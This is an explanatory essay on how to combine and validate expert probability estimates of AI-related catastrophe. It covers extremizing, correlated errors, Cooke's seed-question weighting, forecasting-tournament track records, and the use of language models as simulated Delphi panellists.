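Extremizing has generally improved averages of ordinary forecasts, but the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or none, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). In the model in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the more information experts share, the weaker the case for extremizing and the more often the analyst should make the average less extreme instead. Delphi and IDEA panellists have spent weeks showing one another their reasons, and many had read the same papers before they started, so their averages probably need little extremizing.

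A worse problem for rare events is that the formula pushes every estimate below 50% towards zero. The analyst should instead move the estimate away from the prior, meaning what people would have believed before they saw the evidence. Suppose the prior for some catastrophe is 0.1%, and two panellists separately find evidence that raises it to 1%. Each panellist's evidence multiplies the odds by about ten, so together they justify an estimate of about 9%. Squaring the pooled odds gives 0.01%, which is about 900 times too low and even lower than the prior. If the two had read the same report, the right answer would be 1%.

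The result is also very sensitive to the power. With a = 1.25, the 1.6% from the five panellists becomes 0.6%, and with a = 2.5 it becomes 0.003%. On geopolitical questions, analysts can choose the power that would have worked best on past forecasts, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. Organisers should leave the average alone unless they know the prior and have good reason to think the panellists drew on separate evidence.

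### What the MIT averages may hide

The MIT Delphi's probabilities of catastrophe are arithmetic means across the panel. This is practical because the means for the five levels of harm still add up to 100%, which medians usually would not. But Saeri and colleagues found that the panel disagreed most sharply about severity in the tails, so a mean may be a poor guide to what most of the panel thinks.

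The published interval for dangerous capabilities gives a rough idea of how much the panellists disagreed. A 95% interval for a mean extends about two standard errors either way, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. The interval from 16.9% to 26.4% is 9.5 points wide, and 120 panellists claimed expertise in this risk. If all of them answered, the standard deviation was about 27 percentage points, more than the mean of 21.5%. Nobody can answer below 0%, so a spread this large suggests many low answers and a smaller number of very high ones.

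For example, 30 people at 67% and 90 people at about 6% would produce almost exactly the published mean and interval. The median would be 6%, and three-quarters of the panel would put the chance of catastrophe below the 10% in the study's headline. The real answers are surely less tidy, but Saeri and colleagues could easily print the median beside each mean. The mean may still be the better number for a spending decision, but if the answers were split this way, it would be wrong to write that "experts" in general think the chance is over 10%.

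### Why 272 people may count as three

Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. It does not remove errors that everyone shares, however many people answer.

Let r be the correlation between any two panellists' errors. If everyone's errors are equally large and equally correlated, the average of n estimates is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

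effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 272 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is 272 / 82.3, or about 3.3.

| Panel size | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 34 | 34 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 120 | 120 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, however large the panel. This may partly explain why, in the studies Hanea and colleagues review, five to twelve experts were enough for a fairly robust average and adding more helped very little. It also means that a panel benefits more from variety than from size. Twelve people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as 5.7 independent experts, which is better than 272 people with a correlation of 0.3.

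Nobody knows the correlation between panellists' errors on AI risk, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Discussion probably raises the correlation. Organisers can't estimate it from the answers to a single question, because a shared error moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. They need a set of questions whose correct answers they can check.

Saeri and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the panel's own answers and seeing how much the mean varies. The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% therefore shows roughly where the mean might have fallen if they had recruited a different 120 people in the same way. It does not account for errors that all such people might share. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the spread of the answers would imply a shared error with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage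 points. The margin around the mean would be about 34 points either way instead of about five. That margin extends below zero, so it can't serve as an actual interval, but it shows how little of the uncertainty the published interval might include.

### Errors in a chain of factors

Shared errors do even more damage when the analyst multiplies estimates together. SaferAI's ransomware model has ten factors. If all ten are 20% too high, the result is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the correct value. If five are 20% too high and five are 20% too low, the result is only about 18% too low. Whether the errors run in the same direction therefore matters much more than their size. Experts who overestimate what AI can do will tend to err upwards on every factor, although they can't overestimate a 90% chance of success by 20%, because the estimate would exceed 100%.

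Very large errors are most likely to come from the quantities, such as the number of attackers, because the nine experts disagreed far more about them than about the probabilities. Murray and colleagues noticed that one expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Since the factors are multiplied together, a mistake like this divides the result by at least three.

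Multiplying the experts' best guesses would cause a different error. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which for a lopsided quantity is well below the average. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose mean is:

mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

If the number of attackers is most likely 20 but could be anywhere from 10 to 200, the mean is 48, or 2.4 times the best guess. If the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are equally lopsided, multiplying the three best guesses understates the expected harm by a factor of about 14.

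SaferAI avoided this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. Each run picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies them. Keeping each expert's answers together can change the result a great deal. If one expert expects 100 successful attacks a year that cost $10 million each, and another expects 10 that cost $1 million each, their totals are $1 billion and $10 million, with a mean of $505 million. If the first expert had paired 100 attacks with $1 million, and the second 10 attacks with $10 million, both totals would be $100 million. Averaging each factor separately would give 55 attacks at $5.5 million each, or about $300 million, in both cases.

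Sampling experts in this way amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of their estimates, so a few high estimates can dominate the result. In the human panel's results, the mean total risk with AI was above the interquartile range, so more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were lower than the average a reader would probably quote.

The simulation can't correct ranges that are too narrow. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean. The correlation averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert, so some experts stayed just as sure when their colleagues disagreed. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that simple ways of combining claims often wrongly assume that the claims are independent, but they believe that ranges and simulation still let them reach overall conclusions with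 high confidence. That seems too optimistic, because a simulation passes on only the uncertainty that experts report and leaves out any mistake that all nine share.

### Choosing a rule and showing the rest

The organisers should choose the averaging rule before they see any answers. Otherwise they can pick 1% or 7.3% afterwards, and even honest people will find good reasons for the figure they expected. The rule should also cover zeros, apparent misreadings and panellists who leave. Setting it takes an hour, and the organisers can still publish other calculations if they label them as additions. The main figure should be the median for a report on expert opinion and normally the arithmetic mean for a decision about spending. Equal weights are a reasonable default, since Hanea and colleagues find that they often do about as well as more elaborate schemes. Only measured performance on similar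 questions would justify unequal weights.

The easiest improvement is to print all three averages side by side. Readers who see a mean of 7.3% beside a median of 1% can tell that a few high answers raised the mean. Campaigners on each side may quote whichever number suits them, but this is easier when a report gives only one number and its critics calculate another.

The full set of answers is even more useful. A small panel can publish every estimate without names, and a large one can report how many people in each group answered below 0.1%, between 0.1% and 1%, and so on. If organisers worry that an unusual answer will reveal who gave it, they can merge the outermost bands.

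Analysts sometimes drop the highest and lowest answers before averaging. In the example with five panellists, this leaves 0.5%, 1% and 5%, with a mean of 2.2%. The method is less even-handed than it looks, because dropping the 30% removes most of the estimated risk while dropping the 0.1% makes little difference. Leaving out each person in turn and reporting the range is more informative. The arithmetic mean then runs from 1.7% to 9.1%, the geometric mean of odds from 0.7% to 3.2%, and the median from 0.75% to 3%, so none of the three gives a stable answer with so few people.

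In a model with many factors, changing one at a time can't show what happens if the experts are too worried or too relaxed about everything, so the analyst should also raise or lower them all together. If a ten-factor model puts the annual damage at $100 million, multiplying or dividing every factor by 1.2, which most people wouldn't call a large error, gives a range from about $16 million to about $620 million.

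## Testing whether a panel's estimates can be trusted

A single period without a catastrophe is a weak test of a small probability estimate, as the comparison of the XPT's extinction forecasts showed. If one panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, a decade without one favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 99.9/99, or about 1.009. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by a factor of ten, but that evidence would come too late to act on.

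Larger estimates are only a little easier to test. If dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe by late 2030, someone who said 1% will have given that outcome only 1.26 times the probability that the MIT Delphi panel gave it, with its estimate of 21.5% for a catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Organisers therefore have to score panellists on something other than the catastrophe, then judge how well that score indicates the accuracy of their catastrophe estimates.

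### Seed questions and Cooke's weights

A seed question is one whose answer the organisers know, or will soon know, but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The organisers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, and the experts' middle estimates averaged 533.

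In the 1980s, Roger Cooke developed the "classical model", a method that weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose true values are known to the analysts but not to the experts. For each seed question, experts give a median and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. They answer the study's main questions in the same way. Analysts have applied the method to nuclear safety and to the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

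The analyst gives each expert two scores. One is statistical accuracy, Cooke's term for calibration. It is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would do at least this badly by chance. With ten seeds, such an expert should have about one true value fall outside the 90% ranges. Three or more would fall outside by chance about 7% of the time, but seven or more would do so only about once in 110,000 times. The full score also depends on how many true values fall on each side of the expert's medians.

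The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving enormous ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information

Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions. The scores in this example are invented.

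| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide ranges that usually contain the truth | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 77% |
| B, narrower ranges that miss more often | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 23% |
| C, very narrow ranges that usually miss | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.0003 | 0% |

Expert C sounds the most certain but has no influence on the result, whereas a simple average would give C a third of the weight. Many experts are like C. Cooke and colleagues reviewed 530 experts from 49 studies, and about three-quarters of them had such poor statistical accuracy that a well-calibrated expert would do as badly by chance less than 5% of the time.

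### Whether the weights improve the estimate

The true values of the quantities experts estimate rarely become known, so researchers usually test the weights on held-back seeds. They calculate weights from 80% of the seeds, use them to predict the rest, and repeat this for every possible split, of which there are 45 with ten seeds. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

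This is strong evidence that the weights do better on the score used in Cooke's method, but the gain comes from narrower ranges. On the held-back seeds, the weighted combinations had lower statistical accuracy than equal weights, averaging 0.43 against 0.54. Readers of a study on catastrophe may prefer a wide range that contains the truth to a narrow one that might miss it.

Performance weighting also improves the central estimate modestly. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining whole distributions, while the weights reduced the error by only a further factor of about 1.13.

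Other researchers were less convinced. According to Colson and Cooke, Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 earlier studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests held back one seed question at a time, which is biased against performance weights, and that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from published ones. Bolger and Rowe also criticised the method, and Cooke's *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) defended it with public data on experts' performance. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and collaborators, but anyone can download the data and check it.

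Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are more skilled than others or just luckier. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts with no consistent skill. If the differences were luck, the real experts' average statistical accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They conclude that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights, but this doesn't follow. If one expert always guesses somewhat too high and a slightly better one always guesses too low, their simple average may beat any weighting that favours the better expert.

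The weights can also be very unstable in small panels. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues held back three seeds at a time. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 splits, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. A panel of nine AI experts could therefore end up reporting one person's opinion, and choosing a few different seeds might have made it someone else's.

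### Whether skill on seeds carries over

Hanea and colleagues say that seeds must resemble the target questions in subject and format, and that researchers still know little about how well experts do in neighbouring subjects. Cooke and colleagues similarly acknowledge that results on held-back seeds might not extend to the real questions if the differences between experts come from something peculiar to the seeds.

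Good seed questions should be fairly easy to find for SaferAI's ransomware panel. The organisers could ask how many attacks on small companies the police will record next quarter, or what share of victims will pay. Someone who answers these well probably understands the business of ransomware, which makes up much of what the panel has to estimate. For a panel on AI systems escaping human control, organisers could ask about benchmark scores or safety tests, but a person can follow all the latest results and still be wrong about whether control will fail.

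Ten seed questions are also too few to test how well an expert judges very unlikely outcomes. Suppose that events to which a panellist gives a 1% chance actually happen 5% of the time. The chance that none of ten such events happens is 60%, compared with 90% if the panellist's 1% is right. A perfect record on ten questions therefore hardly distinguishes an accurate panellist from one who underestimates rare events by a factor of five.

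Panels should still use seed questions, whose answers can be checked. Hanea and colleagues argue that validation is nearly impossible without them, and they can expose overconfident panellists and errors that the whole panel shares. An AI panel should normally weight its members equally for its main estimate, publish the performance-weighted estimate beside it and report how the panel did on each seed question.

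### How the XPT's forecasters did

Near-term forecasts can serve as seed questions whose answers nobody knows yet. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the results. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for exam questions in many subjects and QuALITY for understanding long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

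| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four questions were independent tests, the product of their ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four results reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so the real factor is much smaller, perhaps not much higher than the ratio for a single question.

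The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

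Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend either.

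The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This makes the test a poor guide to judgment about catastrophe, since a rule that always predicts no catastrophe scores well every year until one happens.

The Institute also tested whether forecasters' short-run accuracy correlated with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither worried nor unworried forecasters can therefore claim that the tournament's most accurate members agree with them. A weak link may still exist, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely and, even with all 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would not have been significant.

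More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he has, and the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 if he hasn't.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI, though not on every measure. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of its organiser, AI Digest. Three-quarters of respondents saw a more than 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

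| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technological advances as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

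The group got some benchmarks nearly right, but underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

The surprises were larger the next year. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the score reached 94% by September.

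The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd's review is informal, and many of the forecasts depend on the same underlying trend, so they aren't dozens of separate failures. But the direction of the errors is consistent with older evidence. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament on the website Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

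### Whether underestimating AI means underestimating the risk

Faster progress matters for estimates over short periods. Suppose a panellist expects dangerous AI systems to arrive in 2040 and to carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each following year. The risk by 2045 is then about 0.5%. If the systems arrive in 2028 instead, the risk by 2045 is about 1.7%, more than three times as high. The risk by 2100 rises only from 5.8% to 7%, unless the earlier arrival also raises the yearly risk by leaving people less time to prepare.

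Some of the errors concern danger more directly. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI attributes the miss mainly to forecasters' doubts that models could give non-experts meaningful help. That error is evidence against low estimates of the risk of AI-aided biological attacks, although the rating describes what a model could help someone do, not how many people will try or succeed.

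Sceptics can reply that their low estimates never relied on slow progress. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration already gave very capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If the sceptics' whole 0.12% risk of existential catastrophe depends on such AI, certainty that it will arrive would raise the estimate only to 0.13%. Benchmark scores don't test their main belief, that humans will stay in charge of such AI this century.

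They can also point to effects that forecasters did not underestimate. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large impact on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Catastrophes depend on what people do with AI and how well others defend against it, so harm may also grow more slowly than test scores.

On balance, the forecasting record is a good reason to raise low estimates for the next few years if they were based on AI being too weak to cause harm. It is a much weaker reason to raise estimates for 2100 from people who already expected very capable AI. Conditional questions like SaferAI's largely avoid errors about timing, because they ask for an estimate of what happens once AI can solve a task, whenever that is.

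### Predicting what other panellists will say

Organisers can test how well panellists predict one another's answers, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, without waiting until 2100. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the XPT used a test of this kind, "reciprocal scoring", to reward forecasts on its long-run questions. In a simple version, each panellist gives their own probability and predicts another group's median, and the organisers pay more for closer predictions.

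Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. People who predicted those forecasts more accurately would therefore tend to have lower estimates of the risk. This might mean that people who understand others' arguments have better judgment, but the same pattern can appear when nobody has better judgment. Suppose a large panel's median is 1%, and each member guesses it by going halfway, in ratio terms, from their own estimate to the real median, so that a member whose estimate is 4% guesses 2%.

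| Own estimate | Guess at the median | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.32% | 0.7 |
| 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 3.2% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 7.1% | 6.1 |

The people with the highest estimates get the worst scores because their views are furthest from the median. The scores would be the same whether the true chance were 0.1% or 50%. Measuring errors as ratios would give the panellists at 0.1% and 10% the same score, but would still favour the person whose own view is typical.

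Such scoring may also reward conformity. If organisers pay people for how close their own forecasts come to another group's median, a panellist with strong private evidence for 10% loses money by reporting that figure unless the others have the same evidence. Two groups could each write 1% because they expect the other to do so, even if everyone privately believes 10%. Organisers can reduce this danger by asking separately for people's own beliefs and not basing payment for those answers on how close they are to the group's. Predictions of others' forecasts are still useful for finding out whether opponents understand each other.

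Organisers also have to distinguish forecasts of what panel members will say from forecasts of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's long-running expert panel, LEAP, asked what percentage of its members would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate could expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The Institute changed its wording after readers objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

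### Checking answers against one another

Organisers can check a panellist's estimates for contradictions without knowing the true answers. If a panellist gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the total chance of an AI catastrophe must be at least 5%. Someone who puts that total at 1% has to change at least one of the three figures. The chance of a catastrophe by 2050 also can't exceed the chance by 2100.

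Murray and colleagues noticed that one expert in SaferAI's ransomware panel gave identical estimates for a factor regardless of how difficult a task the AI model could solve. The expert may have thought the tasks irrelevant to that factor, so the estimates aren't strictly contradictory, but the organisers have good reason to ask the expert about them.

Organisers can also check whether experts are less sure when they disagree with the group. In the ransomware panel, experts tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's mean. The correlation averaged 0.38 across experts, but varied from 0.08 for one to 0.8 for another.

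A high correlation suggests that an expert takes disagreement seriously, but the expert may still be wrong. An expert who knows something the others have missed should be confident in an estimate far from the group's, and would get a low score. Some correlation would also appear automatically if the calculation mixed probabilities with amounts of money, because estimates in dollars have both wider ranges and larger distances from the mean. Murray and colleagues warn that all the experts might be far from the true value.

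### Finding errors that everyone shares

Suppose all nine ransomware experts overestimate AI's help to criminals by a factor of three. Their answers could still be coherent, they could predict one another's estimates exactly, and their ranges could widen whenever they disagreed. None of these checks would reveal the error, because each compares the panel's answers only with one another.

Seed questions and near-term forecasts can reveal a bias that the whole panel shares, because the panel's answers can be checked against the facts. If the panel's median is equally likely to be too high or too low, it would be too high on at least nine of ten independent seed questions only about 1% of the time. A panel with that record probably shares a bias. The XPT's scoring revealed a shared error, since experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI but both expected too little progress. Weighting forecasters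 by performance would not have removed this error, because an average of estimates that are all too low is also too low, however they are weighted.

Even these tests reveal only errors on the questions that organisers ask. A panel could forecast benchmarks perfectly and still share a mistaken belief about whether people can control very capable AI. The most useful new questions would therefore be about the steps between capability and catastrophe. Organisers could ask how many AI-aided attacks will shut down a hospital next year, or how much further novices will get with a difficult but harmless laboratory task if an AI model helps them. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data, so collecting the answers would also give the next panel better data to start from.

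## Using language models as simulated panellists

A panel of people takes months, costs a lot and loses members, so some researchers have tried using language models to simulate the experts. The organisers give a model a description of a specialist, such as a malware analyst, and ask for an estimate with reasons. They repeat this for several other specialists, show each one a summary of all the answers and ask for revised estimates. Simulated panellists don't drop out or get tired, and the organisers can rerun the panel if they find a mistake in a question.

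Simulating a panel with language models saves a lot of time and money. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated SaferAI's pilot study with five simulated experts, which took five minutes and cost $1.69. Repeating the ransomware study, which had taken nine people weeks or months, took about eleven minutes and cost $11 with one model and $76 with another.

### How a simulated panel runs

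Lorenz and Fritz's cybersecurity panel has five personas: a network defence specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona's description includes a way of reasoning. For example, the malware analyst works upwards from technical details, while the intelligence analyst starts from attackers' past behaviour.

Every persona receives the same evidence. The rounds follow the usual Delphi pattern, and the model also acts as the mediator who summarises the answers. The panel's answer is the mean of the personas' answers in the last round.

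Organisers can also choose whether to keep a simulated expert's earlier answers in the conversation. If each question starts a new conversation, earlier answers can't anchor later ones, but the answers may contradict one another. A single long conversation makes the answers more consistent, but an early mistake may carry through to the end.

### Tests against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz first had their panels estimate how well AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity benchmarks, because they could check those answers. Besides Cybench, they chose BountyBench, which tests whether agents can find, exploit and repair flaws in real systems, and CyberGym, in which agents must produce working demonstrations of 1,507 known vulnerabilities. The researchers hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. They used GPT-5.1 and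 Claude Opus 4.1, both old by the standards of late 2026.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. In a revised version, it is 0.91 to 0.98. On BountyBench, using the average score for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79, so the panels added some information beyond the type of task. Memory doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers asked the models to recall Cybench scores without any other information, the average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 for the panels.

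The estimates also responded to evidence. On Cybench, the correlation was around zero or negative without the names of the benchmark and the agents, and above 0.85 with full information. Most of the gain came from knowing which agent had earned the score. On BountyBench, the correlation was about 0.82 with the anonymous numbers alone, because a table of ten agents and three types of task already contains strong patterns.

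Lorenz and Fritz describe these as necessary conditions for a reliable panel, but a panel that meets them may still be wrong about quantities nobody can observe. Meeting them is especially weak evidence of accuracy about catastrophes, because the benchmark task is mostly interpolation. One simulated expert estimated that GPT-4o would score around 30% because it seemed weaker than a model that had scored 38% and stronger than one that had scored 22.5%. There are no such neighbouring cases for human extinction.

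An error of 4.5 percentage points is a good result when most scores are in the tens of percent. But if the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, an estimate 4.5 points too high is 46 times the true value. A high correlation would not rule out such an error, because estimates that were all ten times the true values would still correlate perfectly with them.

The panels were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39–80% of the time, even on these fairly easy questions.

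### Agreement with human panels

In the SaferAI pilot, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from Group A's by only 5.0 points on average, so they must have differed from Group B's by at least 11.6. Group B doubted that skill at puzzles carries over to real attacks, and the panel's agreement with Group A doesn't show that Group A was right. The Opus 4.1 panel's estimates were higher still, differing from Group A's by 12.8 points on average.

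On the third task, the simulated experts differed most from the human groups. They put the criminals' chance of success at 51–61%, compared with 30–39% for the human groups. The human experts had noticed that this task took a long time but wasn't especially difficult, and the models may have treated the time as a sign of difficulty.

SaferAI ran its own comparison for the ransomware scenario, with five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the simulated panel's figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 55% lower, its total is about one-eleventh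 of the human panel's. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

Lorenz and Fritz's panels also gave probabilities close to the human panel's, but their estimates of quantities differed from it, and not always in the same direction. These are the median estimates after feedback, for an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark task.

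| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker a year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts a year for the human panel, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. Anthropic makes both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, yet Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were well below the human panel's, while Opus 4.1's were far above them. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of this difference. Whatever the cause, organisers can't correct a simulated panel by assuming that models always guess too low.

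GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 gave much the same reasons for their very different figures. Both mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market in every final answer about these quantities. Across all the ransomware questions, including the human panel's answers, the kinds of reasons given explained only about 2% of the variation in estimates beyond what the panel and the question explained. A sensible reason is therefore weak evidence that the estimate it supports is sensible.

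A third comparison used a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that simulated panels follow human ones closely near known baselines and diverge when they have to extrapolate further. Estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe means extrapolating about as far from a known baseline as possible.

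### When better AI seems to lower the risk

SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes estimated that an AI model would help criminals less if it could solve a harder task. This was inconsistent, because the instructions said the model could also solve all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack, or that the official difficulty ranking was wrong. They add that the human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give estimates that rose steadily with difficulty.

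In two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the reduction occurred because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline without AI. This lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

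Suppose the most likely baseline number of attackers is 20, with a range of 10 to 200. SaferAI's formula gives a mean of 48. If a simulated expert thinks AI makes no difference and repeats the 20, but with a range of 10 to 40, the mean falls to about 22. The model then shows AI cutting the number of attackers by more than half, although the expert's best guess has not changed. Organisers can catch this by having the same simulated experts re-estimate the baseline range and using that as the comparison.

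### One model playing several experts

SaferAI's simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones. Murray and colleagues say this could reflect genuine agreement or personas that are too similar. Lorenz and Fritz's results support the second explanation. In the first round on ransomware, different personas played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona played by different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

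This is a clear case of false consensus. An organiser who used only one of the models would see five simulated experts agree to within about half a point and might conclude that the question was settled, even though five experts played by the other model would agree just as closely on a different answer. When the researchers replaced the five specialists in the pilot with five identical superforecasters, the estimates changed by only two or three points on average. If the personas' errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is only a guess, any number of personas is worth at most 1.25 independent experts by the formula for correlated errors.

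Feedback can also lead a panellist to abandon a correct answer. In the ransomware study, panellists had to estimate the average ransom and were told in their information sheet that 30% of victims pay and that victims who pay hand over $550,000. The organisers wanted the average among victims who pay, and the human panel read the question that way. Four of the five Opus 4.1 panellists instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000 for the easiest task. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and one notably higher estimate, it cut its answer to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward."

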